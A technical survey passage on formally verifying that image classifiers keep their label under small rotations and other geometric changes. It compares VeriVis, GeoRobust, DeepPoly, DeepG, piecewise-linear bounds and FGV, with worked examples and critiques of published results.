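In the example, (i′, j′) is (9.987, 0.5), the fraction is 0.99875, and the formula gives 2.87° again. The version printed in the VeriVis paper has i·j + i′·j′ in the numerator, which would give about 87°, so it is presumably a misprint.

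For every pixel, the procedure computes the angles at which the pixel's path crosses a halfway line within the range. It merges these critical angles into one sorted list and runs the network on the corresponding images. Pei and colleagues run it at the critical angles, where the result depends on how the program rounds a tie. A careful checker would also run it at one angle between each pair of neighbouring critical angles.

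A 28×28 digit has few distinct rotated images within ±5°. In a turn of up to 5°, no source point moves more than 1.25 pixels horizontally or vertically, so it crosses at most one halfway line in each direction. Over all 784 pixels, clockwise and counterclockwise turns produce 1,864 crossings. The pixel grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so the crossings come in groups of four that share an angle. This leaves at most 466 critical angles, which divide the range into at most 467 intervals, each with a single image. A small classifier can check a few hundred digits in very little time. If it labels them all correctly, including any images produced by ties at the critical angles, the ±5° property is proved for the rounded version of rotation.

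### How the count grows

Pei and colleagues bound the number of critical angles for an image with n pixels by O(n²), reasoning that each pixel can land on at most about n positions. This bound is loose, because each pixel's circular path crosses a number of grid lines proportional to the image's width. The number of critical angles in a fixed range therefore grows roughly as n^1.5.

The paper's introduction gives 95,496 as the maximum number of angles for a 299×299 image within ±2°, but its results table lists that number for 224×224 images and 225,552 for 299×299. The table is almost certainly right, because a rough count of crossings gives about 98,000 for the smaller size and 233,000 for the larger.

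These numbers are large but manageable, and they don't depend on the network. VeriVis treats the network as a black box and uses only its outputs. For the rounded property, the method is sound and complete, whatever the number or type of layers. The verifier that took more than ten hours on a network with 300 ReLUs had to analyze each ReLU, whereas VeriVis only runs the network. VeriVis also tests the network in the floating-point arithmetic the program actually uses, so the gap between real numbers and rounded ones doesn't arise.

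### What VeriVis found

Pei and colleagues applied VeriVis to fifteen vision systems: six ImageNet classifiers, four networks that steer a car from camera images, and five commercial image-recognition services, including Google's and Amazon's. They tested twelve kinds of change, such as blurring, brightness and rotation. They did not test rotation on the commercial services because each query cost money and took time. Testing 95,496 angles for one image would have cost about $95 at $0.001 per query, and would have taken about a day at the 0.9 seconds Google's service needed to answer each query.

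The experiments on the six classifiers rotated ten images by up to 2° and required each classifier to keep the label it gave the unrotated image. The table shows the average number of critical angles per image at which the label changed.

| Classifier | Image width | Critical angles (maximum) | Angles with a changed label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 224 | 95,496 | 8,783 | 9.2% |
| VGG-19 | 224 | 95,496 | 25,308 | 26.5% |
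| MobileNet | 224 | 95,496 | 11,459 | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 95,496 | 9,758 | 10.2% |
| Xception | 299 | 225,552 | 10,604 | 4.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 299 | 225,552 | 45,643 | 20.2% |

All six networks gave wrong answers at thousands of angles within a range less than half as wide as ±5°. But ten images is a small sample, and an average doesn't show how the errors are distributed among them. An average error rate of 10% could mean that every image failed at a tenth of its angles, or that one image failed at every angle and the other nine at none.

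The paper's best-known figure, that VeriVis verified 31.7% of test images on average, equals the mean of four results for one classifier, MobileNet, on 100,000 ImageNet test images. Those results cover median smoothing, erosion, dilation and mirror reflection, but not rotation, and each property involves only three or four altered images. MobileNet's ordinary accuracy on the same images was 70.7%. Pei and colleagues observed that fewer images are verified as a property gets more complex to check, so the share for rotation was probably lower.

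On a laptop with a graphics card, checking one image for rotation took about 12 minutes with VGG-19, the slowest of the classifiers. Without batching, the check would have taken nearly three hours. Widening the range to ±5° would raise the number of distinct rotated images to about 240,000 for a 224×224 image, and the time to about half an hour.

Testing combined changes takes much longer, because VeriVis has to test every pairing of their critical values. Rotation within ±2° together with 200 brightness settings gives 19 million images, which would take about 40 hours to test for one photograph at the same speed.

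### Where enumeration fails

The proof covers only images made by rounding to the nearest pixel. With rounding, the pixel at the right end of the white bar, in row 13 and column 23, stays at 1 until about 3.0° and then drops to 0. With bilinear interpolation, it decreases continuously from 1 to 0.17. A network could correctly classify every image in which that pixel is black or white and still misclassify one in which it is grey. A VeriVis proof therefore does not establish whether the property holds as the earlier sections defined it.

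The method also cannot be extended to that property, because the set of images is then uncountable and there are no intervals in which one image can represent the rest. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation and Lipschitz Optimisation*, make the same distinction between VeriVis and their own work, noting that continuous ranges "do not allow exhaustive evaluation".

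If the program stored each interpolated value as one of 256 grey levels, the set of distinct rotated images would be finite again. But the pixel at the end of the bar alone would pass through about 210 levels between 0° and 5°, and the critical angles would depend on the picture's content as well as its size.

### GeoRobust: searching for the worst angle

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, which keeps bilinear interpolation and also treats the network as a black box. GeoRobust searches for the angle with the lowest margin.

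The search relies on Lipschitz continuity, which means that the margin never changes by more than some fixed number K per degree. The first section used such a bound to extend a test result to nearby angles. If K is 200 per degree and the margin never falls below 1, each query guarantees the label for just under 0.005° on either side, so slightly more than 1,000 evenly spaced queries prove the ±5° property.

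Wang and colleagues note that computing the smallest valid K for a network is NP-hard. A larger value is also valid, but the number of queries grows in proportion to it. They therefore build on DIRECT, an optimisation method from 1993 that does not require K.

The invented margin from the first section, (θ − 3.4)(θ − 3.6), illustrates the search. GeoRobust first queries 0°, where the margin is 12.24. It then cuts the range into thirds and queries the centres of the two outer thirds. The margin is 46.7 at −3.33° but only 0.018 at 3.33°, so GeoRobust cuts the right-hand third again. Each further cut around 3.33° brings the queries closer together. The fourth cut leads to a query at 3.46°, where a margin of −0.008 refutes the property. The test at eleven whole degrees had missed this dip.

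A search that always cut the interval with the lowest margin at its centre could miss a lower margin elsewhere. DIRECT therefore cuts every interval that might contain the lowest margin for some possible value of K. If K is small, the best candidates are intervals with a low margin at the centre. If K is large, they are the widest intervals, where the margin can fall furthest. Every round cuts at least one of the widest intervals, so the search eventually explores every part of the range. GeoRobust cuts more intervals per round than DIRECT because a graphics card can run a batch of images in little more time than one.

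### What the guarantee assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that the search converges. For rotation alone, after T rounds, the lowest margin found is within K/(T + 1) of the true minimum, where K is measured with the range scaled to length 1. They also prove that rotation with bilinear interpolation is Lipschitz continuous, so applying it before a Lipschitz-continuous network gives a Lipschitz-continuous function. They cite earlier work showing that common types of network are Lipschitz continuous, rather than proving it for any particular network.

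The assumption that some K exists is mild, but the theorem depends on the value of K, which nobody knows, so a user can't tell how many rounds are enough. When the search stops, GeoRobust uses an estimate instead. It takes the steepest slope between any two points it has queried, multiplies this by half the width of the interval with the lowest margin, and subtracts the result from that margin. If the remainder is positive, it counts the image as verified.

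This can go wrong in two ways. Wang and colleagues state as a condition that the interval with the lowest margin so far contains the true minimum, but it may not. Even if it does, the margin may fall more steeply between queried points than any slope the search has observed.

Suppose the margin is 1 at every angle except for a dip to −1 that is 0.02° wide. In their tests with a single kind of change, Wang and colleagues allowed five levels of cuts, which gives at most 3⁵ = 243 centres. Over the ±5° range these are 0.04° apart, so the dip can fit between two of them. If it does, every query returns 1, the steepest observed slope is 0, and the estimated minimum is 1. GeoRobust then counts the image as verified even though the property is false. The margin is Lipschitz continuous, with K = 200 per degree, so it satisfies the theorem's assumption. With the true K, the same 243 queries would have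 left the property undecided.

Without outside knowledge of the network, a black-box method cannot prove that the label stays the same between the rotations it tests, because some other function gives the same answers at all of them and a wrong label in between. VeriVis avoids this problem only because rounding leaves a finite number of distinct rotated images, and it tests them all.

### How well the search works in practice

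As an attack, GeoRobust is fast and effective. It counted 74.8% of CIFAR-10 test images as verified for rotations of up to 10° and 66.4% for rotations of up to 30°. On MNIST, it counted 98.2% as verified for rotations of up to 50°. All three figures match a grid search with 2,000 queries, which Wang and colleagues use as the ground truth.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "ground truth" is also a finite list of tests, and both would miss a sufficiently narrow dip. In these experiments, which also included changes of size, GeoRobust made 244 queries per image on average, almost exactly the 243 that a full grid at its finest level would need. With a single angle to search, it was in effect a grid search. Wang and colleagues also list lower percentages for methods that compute proofs, such as 62.5% for the method of Balunović and colleagues on rotations of up to 10°.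 GeoRobust's higher percentage doesn't make it the stronger verifier, because it can count images as robust that a sound verifier would have to leave undecided.

The search saves more time when several changes are combined. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and a 10% change in size, GeoRobust took about 1,300 queries and 4.5 seconds per image, while testing a grid of 100,000 combinations took 251 seconds. With either method, the network still classified 46% of the images correctly under every combination tested, compared with 74% of unaltered images.

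Wang and colleagues then ran the same combination on eighteen ImageNet classifiers, the largest with about 300 million parameters. The most robust, a large version of Beit, classified 85.6% of unaltered images correctly. It still classified 65.6% correctly under the worst change that GeoRobust found, and the estimated lower bound was positive for 58.2%. Another network, Swin, classified 34.6% correctly under the worst change found, and its estimated lower bound was positive for 13.2%. More than a fifth of Swin's images thus had neither a counterexample nor a positive estimate. The search took at most about 11 seconds per image, so it is practical for comparing large networks.

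Later work on sound verification requires more than an estimate. Batten and colleagues also start from sampled angles, to which they fit limits on each pixel's value. Because these limits are possibly "unsound on non-sampled points", they correct them by bounding the largest violation over the whole range. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that this correction requires a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and they derive theirs from the formula for how the pixel moves. GeoRobust's estimate from observed slopes is unsound by that standard. Both groups can meet it because they apply the Lipschitz step to pixel values, which have an exact formula, and leave the network to a verifier with access to its weights.

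## Proving ±30° for a handwritten digit with linear pixel bounds

Proofs for rotations with bilinear interpolation usually have two stages. The first encloses all the rotated images in a simpler set by bounding every pixel, and the second runs a network verifier on that set.

In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed to be the first proofs of this kind for rotation with interpolation. Their property was slightly stronger than the one in the running example, because it also allowed a small change to every pixel before the rotation. Their verifier, DeepPoly, handles the second stage. Later in 2019, Balunović and colleagues kept DeepPoly but replaced the first stage with DeepG. On one benchmark of handwritten digits, this raised the share of images proved robust to rotations within ±30° from 7.1% to 87.8%.

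### How DeepPoly bounds the scores

DeepPoly works through the network one layer at a time. For every neuron it stores a lowest and a highest possible value, and also a lower and an upper bound written as straight-line expressions in earlier neurons. If a neuron is just a weighted sum of earlier ones, these expressions are exact. A ReLU is exact too if its input cannot change sign. If the input x can be anywhere from l < 0 to u > 0, DeepPoly encloses the output y between two lines:

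λx ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with λ equal to 0 or 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. DeepPoly sets λ to whichever value leaves less area between the lines.

Singh and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Both ReLU inputs range from −2 to 2, so the upper lines are y₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. The lower line is 0 in both cases.

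Bounding the next layer requires the range of y₁ + y₂. Each term is at most 2, so the sum is at most 4. DeepPoly gets a tighter bound by substituting the two upper lines into the sum. The x₂ terms cancel, leaving x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. Singh and colleagues call this step backsubstitution. It takes most of the running time because DeepPoly repeats it for every neuron, going back to the inputs each time.

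The second layer computes z₁ = ReLU(y₁ + y₂) and z₂ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂), and the two class scores are z₁ + z₂ + 1 and z₂. Their ranges, 1 to 5.5 and 0 to 2, overlap, so DeepPoly bounds the difference between the scores, as in Albarghouthi's example. The z₂ terms cancel, leaving z₁ + 1, which is never below 1, so the first class always has the higher score. With ten classes, DeepPoly bounds nine such differences, one for each wrong class.

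DeepPoly also rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, so its proofs allow for the rounding errors of floating-point arithmetic.

### What interval bounds lose

In the first stage, Singh and colleagues ran the rotation program on intervals instead of numbers. For angles from 0° to 5°, the cosine becomes the interval from 0.9962 to 1 and the sine becomes 0 to 0.0872. Each later step takes intervals and returns an interval that is certain to contain the result. At the end, every pixel has a lowest and a highest value, as in the pixel encoding from the section on writing properties.

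These bounds are sound, but each step widens them. Take the pixel in row 13, column 23 again, with u = 9.5 and v = 0.5. The horizontal coordinate of its source point is 9.5 cos θ + 0.5 sin θ, which stays between 9.5 and 9.513 in this range. Interval arithmetic gives 9.464 to 9.544, about six times as wide, because it pairs the cosine of 5° with the sine of 0° for the lower bound and the cosine of 0° with the sine of 5° for the upper bound. The interpolation step then multiplies and adds these intervals, which widens them further.

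Singh and colleagues reduced this loss by splitting the range into n batches and each batch into m parts. They computed interval bounds for every part, then took the smallest box that contained all the parts' boxes in each batch. DeepPoly then had to run only once per batch. With enough parts, each pixel's interval shrinks to the range of values the pixel takes within the batch.

But even perfect intervals do not capture that all the pixels share one angle, so the box for the white bar would still contain the impossible image with both ends darkened. Only more batches help with this, not more parts, and each extra batch needs another run of the verifier.

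### Bounds that follow the angle

Linear pixel bounds replace the two fixed limits with two straight-line functions of the angle:

w_l θ + b_l ≤ pixel value ≤ w_u θ + b_u.

Each pixel has its own four numbers, but all pixels share the same angle θ. DeepPoly can therefore continue its backsubstitution past the pixels to θ, and terms in θ can cancel.

For the white bar, this solves the problem completely. Let a be the pixel near the right end and b the pixel near the left end. Between −5° and 0°, a stays at 1, and between 0° and 5° it falls to 0.17. The straight line from 1 at −5° to 0.17 at 5° never rises above it. The left pixel behaves the same way in the other direction, so

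a ≥ 0.585 − 0.083θ and b ≥ 0.585 + 0.083θ.

Adding the two lines cancels θ and gives a + b ≥ 1.17. The example's invented margin, a + b − 1, is therefore at least 0.17, which is its true minimum. The box gave a lower bound of −0.66. The lines prove the property over the whole ±5° range without splitting it.

### DeepG on one pixel

A program still has to find such lines for a real pixel, whose value can rise and fall irregularly. DeepG treats the rotation and the interpolation together as a single function of the angle, because working through the rotation formula step by step, as the interval method does, loses some precision each time. It evaluates this function at a few sampled angles, fits a line to the results, and then moves the line far enough to make it valid at every angle in the range.

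Balunović and colleagues work through one pixel of an MNIST digit. In their coordinates, neighbouring pixels are two units apart, so this pixel, at (5, 1), is two and a half columns right of the middle and half a row above it. The angle φ runs from 0 to π/4 radians (45°). The table shows the five sampled angles, the pixel's value at each, and the two lines that DeepG computes.

| Angle φ | Pixel value | First line, 1.07 − 0.90φ | Corrected line, 0.97 − 0.90φ |
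|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The first line comes from linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear expression under linear conditions. Write p(φ) for the pixel's value and φ₁ to φ_N for the sampled angles. DeepG chooses the slope w and the height b that minimise the average gap

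(1/N) Σ (p(φ_i) − b − wφ_i), subject to b + wφ_i ≤ p(φ_i) for every i.

The result is the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, which touches the first and last samples and passes below the other three.

This line is not yet a valid lower bound, because the conditions apply only at the five samples. At φ = 0 the line is at 1.07, and no pixel value can exceed 1. The violation at an angle is the height of the line minus the pixel's value:

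f(φ) = 1.07 − 0.90φ − p(φ).

DeepG finds an upper limit on f over the whole range by bounding how steeply f can change. A crude bound for this pixel follows from its distance to the middle, about 2.55 pixels, which means its source point moves 2.55 pixels per radian. Moving by one pixel horizontally or vertically changes an interpolated value by at most 1, so p changes by at most 2.55 · √2 ≈ 3.6 per radian. The line's slope adds 0.9, so f changes by at most about 4.5 per radian. At φ = 0.4, f is −0.21, so it stays negative for at least 0.046 radians on either side, and the line is a valid bound there.

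If an interval has width h and f changes by at most K per radian inside it, then f is at most its value at the centre plus Kh/2 throughout the interval. DeepG computes this limit for each interval and splits the one with the highest limit. It drops any interval whose limit is no more than a tolerance ε above the largest violation found so far, and stops when none are left. With K = 4.5 throughout and a tolerance of 0.02, 89 equal intervals would be enough for this pixel. DeepG usually needs fewer, because it computes a separate K for each interval and splits only where the limit is still too high.

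DeepG finds K by applying interval arithmetic to the derivative of f. Interval arithmetic was too loose for bounding the pixels directly, but here an overly large K only makes the search take longer, and the answer is still within ε of the true maximum. When the derivative has the same sign throughout an interval, the maximum over that interval is at one end, and DeepG can discard the rest.

For the pixel at (5, 1), with a tolerance of 0.02, the search finds that the largest violation is between 0.08 and 0.10. DeepG lowers the line by 0.10, which gives 0.97 − 0.90φ. This line is below the pixel's value at every angle from 0 to π/4.

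DeepG computes the upper line in the same way and repeats the procedure for every pixel. It computes each pixel's lines independently, so it can process many pixels in parallel.

### How good the lines are

The correction makes the bounds sound for any choice of samples. If the samples are badly placed, the first line fits poorly and DeepG has to move it further. The number of samples therefore affects only how tight the bounds are.

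Balunović and colleagues prove that the lines are "asymptotically optimal". Let G(w, b) be the average gap between the pixel's value and a lower line over the whole range, and let (w*, b*) be the valid line with the smallest possible gap. For every δ > 0 there is a number N_δ such that, if DeepG uses more than N_δ samples, then with high probability

|G(w, b) − G(w*, b*)| < δ + ε.

With enough samples, DeepG's lower and upper lines are almost as good as the best straight lines, apart from the tolerance.

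The theorem compares DeepG's line only with other straight lines, and a strongly curved pixel function may not have a tight linear bound. The theorem also covers only the first stage, so DeepPoly can still fail to prove a true property even when the pixel bounds are as tight as linear bounds can be.

In practice a few samples are enough. Balunović and colleagues varied the settings for rotations of up to 2° combined with scaling of up to 5%.

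| Samples | Tolerance ε | Average gap between the lines | Properties proved | Time to compute the lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 54.8% | 1.1 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 96.5% | 1.2 s |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 97.8% | 4.9 s |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 46.1 s |

The step from the first row to the second matters most and adds a tenth of a second. DeepG shifts each linear bound by the violation plus the tolerance, so a tolerance of 0.1 can move a pixel's bound by a tenth of the full range of pixel values just because the search is imprecise.

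### What DeepG proved

The main experiments compared DeepG with interval bounds. Both methods split each range into the same pieces and passed their bounds to DeepPoly, and Balunović and colleagues chose how finely to refine the intervals so that both methods took about the same time. The MNIST network had three layers and 9,618 neurons, and the CIFAR-10 network had four layers and 45,216 neurons. Both were trained on transformed images and on images with adversarial noise, which makes proofs easier, as the next section discusses. The attack tried 100 random transformations of each image.

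The table lists the experiments that included rotation, except for one on Fashion-MNIST. The last column gives the whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

| Dataset and changes | Attack succeeded | Proved with intervals | Proved with DeepG | DeepG proofs per correctly classified image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation ±30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% | 86 of 98 |
| MNIST: rotation ±5°, scaling ±5%, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% | 34 of 100 or 33 of 97 |
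| MNIST: rotation ±2°, shearing ±2%, scaling ±2%, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.001 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 72.0% | 72 of 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST: rotation ±10°, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.01 | 3.6% | 0.0% | 71.4% | 60 of 84 |
| CIFAR-10: rotation ±10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% | 65 of 74 |
| CIFAR-10: rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 54.2% | 39 of 72 |
| CIFAR-10: rotation ±1°, scaling ±1%, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 54.4% | 43 of 79 |

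All these percentages exclude images that the network misclassified before any change, as do those of Singh and colleagues. This can mislead a reader who compares networks. DeepG's figure is 87.8% for both MNIST at ±30° and CIFAR-10 at ±10°, but the certified accuracy is 86% for MNIST and only 65% for CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues reran both experiments and got the same two accuracies, which they report as shares of all 100 images.

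The denominator also explains the 62.5% in the previous section, which Wang and colleagues listed for DeepG on CIFAR-10 at ±10°. This is 87.8% of 71.2%, the accuracy that Balunović and colleagues give for the network. That accuracy is presumably for the full test set, since 71.2% is not a whole number of images out of 100. The network did slightly better on the 100 sampled images.

For MNIST at ±30°, DeepG left 12 of the 98 images undecided because its bounds were too loose. The published result matches a run by Cohen and colleagues that split the range into ten pieces of 6°. When they split it into sixty pieces of 1°, DeepG proved the property for all 98 images, but the time rose from 48 to 211 seconds per image. Since ±30° includes ±5°, the property in the running example also holds for all 98 images.

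DeepG differs from the interval method by using lines instead of fixed limits and by fitting them to the whole calculation instead of going step by step. To separate the two effects, Balunović and colleagues built an intermediate method that applied lines to each operation in turn. They tested it on translation, scaling and shearing.

| Change | Intervals | Lines, step by step | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
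| Translation by up to 0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
| Scaling by up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shearing by up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

Linear bounds alone help somewhat, but most of the gain comes from fitting them to the whole calculation instead of to each step. This probably also explains the poor single-pass results of Mohapatra and colleagues, whose verifier had to enclose each function in the rotation layer separately.

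The second stage, verification with DeepPoly, becomes the bottleneck as networks grow. On a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons and rotations of up to 2°, computing DeepG's linear bounds took about 25 seconds per image, while DeepPoly took almost nine minutes on average to prove the property or give up. DeepG's bounds allowed proofs for 91.1% of the correctly classified images, compared with 1.3% for interval bounds.

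### Rotation combined with other changes

A camera image rarely differs from a test image by rotation alone. Balunović and colleagues combine several changes by applying the geometric changes together and interpolating once, then multiplying each pixel's value by a contrast factor α and adding a brightness shift β. The property covers every combination of values within the stated ranges. In the second row of the results table, θ ranges from −5° to 5°, the size changes by up to 5%, α ranges from 0.95 to 1.05, and β ranges from −0.01 to 0.01.

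DeepG handles this case with the same three steps. The lower bound gets one slope for each parameter:

w₁θ + w₂s + w₃α + w₄β + b ≤ pixel value,

where s is the change in size. The possible images no longer form a curve but a four-dimensional surface, and a flat bound has more curvature to cover. Splitting is also more expensive. Cutting a single range in half gives two pieces, but cutting four ranges in half gives sixteen, each of which needs its own run of the verifier.

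DeepG proved this combined property for only 34.0% of the digits, even though the property's rotation range is a sixth of the one in the first row. The attack found no failures, so about two thirds of the images remained undecided.

The network may still fail on some of these images. If an image gets the wrong label in 1% of the combinations, 100 random tries have about a 37% chance of missing every failure. But we can't assume that the network does fail on them, because on the same type of network, the undecided images at ±30° turned out to be robust once the pieces were small enough. Nobody appears to have repeated that check for the combined property.

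### Several lines per pixel

The value of the pixel at (5, 1) stays near 1 for the first half of the range and then drops quickly, so no single upper line fits it well. For the five samples, linear programming gives the upper line 1.02 − 0.25φ before correction. At φ = 0.7, this line is at 0.85, while the pixel's value is 0.44.

Batten and colleagues use several lines on each side. Their piecewise-linear bounds, or PWL, have the form

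max over j of (w_j θ + b_j) ≤ pixel value ≤ min over j of (w′_j θ + b′_j).

They use two lines in their experiments. To place them, they first compute the single lines as DeepG does. For the upper side, they split the range at the sample where the pixel's value is furthest above the lower line, which in the example is φ = 0.4, with a gap of 0.21. For each part, they then find the line closest to that part's samples that stays above all five samples.

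For the five samples, this recipe gives the lines 1.02 − 0.25φ for the first half and 1.665 − 1.75φ for the second. The upper bound is the lower of the two lines at each angle. At φ = 0.7 it drops from 0.85 to 0.44, exactly the pixel's value, and the average gap between the upper and lower bounds at the samples falls by about half. The lines still need a Lipschitz correction, which Batten and colleagues compute separately for each segment.

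A second lower line would not tighten the bound here. Any straight line that stays below the first and last samples also stays below the segment joining them, and the single lower line already follows that segment. The region between the bounds must be convex however many lines the method uses, so it cannot follow a dent in the curve. Batten and colleagues note that two segments work best for a curve with one sharp corner. If the curve has many corners, the two lines end up with nearly the same slope. For rotation on MNIST, the advantage over single lines grew steadily up to 15°. The advantage is slight over a very small range because the curve is almost straight.

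The extra lines also require a different verifier. DeepPoly keeps exactly one lower and one upper expression for each variable because, as Singh and colleagues explain, the number of possible bounds could otherwise grow exponentially. If every pixel had two lower lines and a neuron added up p pixels, backsubstitution could use either line for each pixel, which gives 2ᵖ possible lower bounds. For all 784 pixels of a digit, that is about 10²³⁶ bounds.

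Batten and colleagues therefore used VENUS, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming. VENUS accepts any list of linear conditions on the pixels and the angle, so additional lines only add to the list. It also represents each ReLU exactly, with a variable that must be 0 or 1, so it has the same exponential search as all complete verifiers. They limited it to 30 minutes per image in their main comparison.

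That comparison used 50 MNIST images and no splitting. For rotations of up to 10° on a small convolutional network, VENUS proved the property for 20% of the images with single lines and 48% with two. The average time fell from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds because tighter bounds let the solver finish sooner. For the ±5° property on a network with two layers of 256 ReLUs, using two lines made little difference, raising the share proved from 26% to 28%.

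The remaining images in the ±5° test (74% with single lines and 72% with two) count as "falsified". Batten and colleagues describe these as images with valid counterexamples. If both runs used the same 50 images, that is wrong for at least one image, which was falsified with single lines but proved with two. A real rotation that changed its label would have made the proof impossible, so the counterexample must have been an image that satisfied the looser bounds but was not a rotation of the original. The 72% may also include images with such counterexamples, so it does not show how often the network fails under rotation.

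For a direct comparison with DeepG, Batten and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment at ±30°, again with the range in ten pieces. The three results were:

- DeepG's lines with DeepPoly: 86 of 98 images
- single lines with VENUS: 89 of 98
- two lines with VENUS: 91 of 98

Three of the five additional proofs came with the change of verifier, which included adding fixed limits on each pixel to the lines, and the other two came from the second line. Batten and colleagues say much the same about their CIFAR-10 result for rotation of up to 2° and shearing of up to 2%, where they report 54.2% for DeepG, 65.0% for single lines and 66.0% for two. The CIFAR-10 percentages may also use different denominators. DeepG's figure fits 39 of 72 images, but 65.0% and 66.0% give whole numbers of images out of 100 and not out of 72. If Batten and colleagues counted all 100 images, their improvement over DeepG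 is larger than it looks.

Batten and colleagues argue for better bounds over wide ranges because each additional piece needs another run of a slow verifier, which is a strong reason with VENUS. But for MNIST at ±30°, DeepG's single lines with sixty pieces verified seven more images than two lines with ten pieces did. Small pieces work well because a pixel's value changes almost linearly over 1° of rotation. Their main drawback is running time, which later GPU versions of DeepG cut to under a second per image.

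## Proving ±5° on larger images with GPU verifiers and certified training

Splitting the ±30° range more finely let DeepG prove the property for all 98 digits, but each digit took three and a half minutes. Graphics processors (GPUs) apply the same arithmetic to thousands of numbers at once, which makes it practical to check many more pieces. The verifiers FGV and Super-DeepG both use GPUs, but FGV checks thousands of very narrow pieces with crude bounds, while Super-DeepG checks far fewer pieces with DeepG's lines. Both have been run on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and each has proved the ±5° property for less than a fifth of the test images.

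### Why narrow pieces are easier to prove

If a pixel's value follows a smooth curve over a piece of width h, and the second derivative never exceeds M in size, the curve stays within Mh²/8 of the straight line joining its ends. Halving the piece therefore cuts this limit to a quarter. An interval bound has to cover the pixel's whole rise or fall, so halving the piece only halves the bound's width.

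In the white-bar image, the value of the pixel in row 13, column 23 falls by 0.17 between 2° and 3°, so an interval for that piece must be at least 0.17 wide. Over the same piece, however, the curve departs from a straight line by less than 0.00001. To get an interval only 0.001 wide, a verifier would need pieces of about 0.006°.

The lines fit less tightly where the curve has a corner. This pixel's value stays at 1 up to 0° and then starts to fall. The lower line passes 0.415 below the corner over a piece from −5° to 5°, and 0.041 below it over a piece from −0.5° to 0.5°, so the gap here shrinks only in proportion to the width of the piece. However, when the pieces are narrow, this affects only the one that contains the corner.

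Narrow pieces also help in the second stage, when the verifier analyses the network. A single pass with straight-line bounds has to cover averages of rotated images as well, including the double exposures that Mohapatra and colleagues identified. When two images are only 0.1° apart, their average looks like an ordinary picture. Fewer ReLU inputs can also change sign within a narrow piece, and a verifier like DeepPoly treats the remaining ReLUs exactly.

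The verifier runs once per piece and has to succeed on every one. If the range has width W, each piece has width h, and each run takes c seconds, an image takes about cW/h seconds. A developer can therefore choose fast runs on very narrow pieces or slower runs on wider ones.

### FGV: thousands of cheap pieces

Yang and colleagues designed FGV, the Fast Geometric Verifier, to make each piece as cheap as possible. It uses plain intervals for the pixels and for every neuron in the network. Suppose the inputs to a layer have centres μ and may vary by r on either side. For a layer with weights A and constants b, the outputs have

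centre Aμ + b and variation |A|r,

where |A| contains the weights without their signs. A ReLU is applied to the two ends of each interval. A piece costs roughly as much as two ordinary runs of the network, because each layer needs two multiplications instead of one.

Earlier verifiers spent most of their time computing pixel bounds. The interval method of Mohapatra and colleagues took 33 seconds to bound a batch of 256 rotated digits, while FGV takes 0.003 seconds. Part of the gain comes from the GPU, but FGV was still 135 times faster when Yang and colleagues ran it on a CPU, one image at a time.

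FGV exploits the fact that the interpolation weights depend on the angle and the size of the image but not on what the image shows. Take the pixel in row 13, column 23 again, and a piece from 2° to 2.25°. Its source point lies between 9.510 and 9.514 horizontally and between 0.127 and 0.168 vertically. This gives four intervals for the weights:

- row 13: 0.627 to 0.668
- row 14: 0.332 to 0.373
- column 23: 0.986 to 0.990
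- column 24: 0.010 to 0.014

Only the four old pixels where these rows and columns meet can contribute, and the other 780 have weight zero. FGV computes the weights of all old pixels for all new pixels in parallel, then keeps a list of the nonzero weights. It reuses this list for every image in the batch, so it only has to multiply the weights by each image's pixel values and add up the results. For the white bar, interval arithmetic gives the pixel a range of 0.624 to 0.671, slightly wider than its true range of 0.627 to 0.668.

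At this speed, Yang and colleagues could test all 10,000 images in a test set, instead of the 100 or 200 used in earlier work.

### Training methods that make proofs easier

Intervals lose much more precision inside the network, where they again ignore how values change together. If pixels a and b are always equal, a neuron that computes 5a − 5b always has the value 0, but pixel intervals 0.01 wide give it an interval 0.1 wide. Ordinary training doesn't discourage such pairs of large, opposing weights. After several layers, the intervals may be too wide to prove anything.

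DeepG's bounds are tighter, but they too depend on how the network was trained. Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network in six ways and tried to prove that its label survives shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction. Augmentation trains the network on randomly shifted copies of the images. PGD (projected gradient descent) searches for pixel noise that raises the network's error and trains it on the noisy images. DiffAI computes sound bounds for such noise and trains the network on the worst case within them.

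| Training | Accuracy without shifts | Attack succeeded | Proved with intervals | Proved with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% | 52.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 46.5% |
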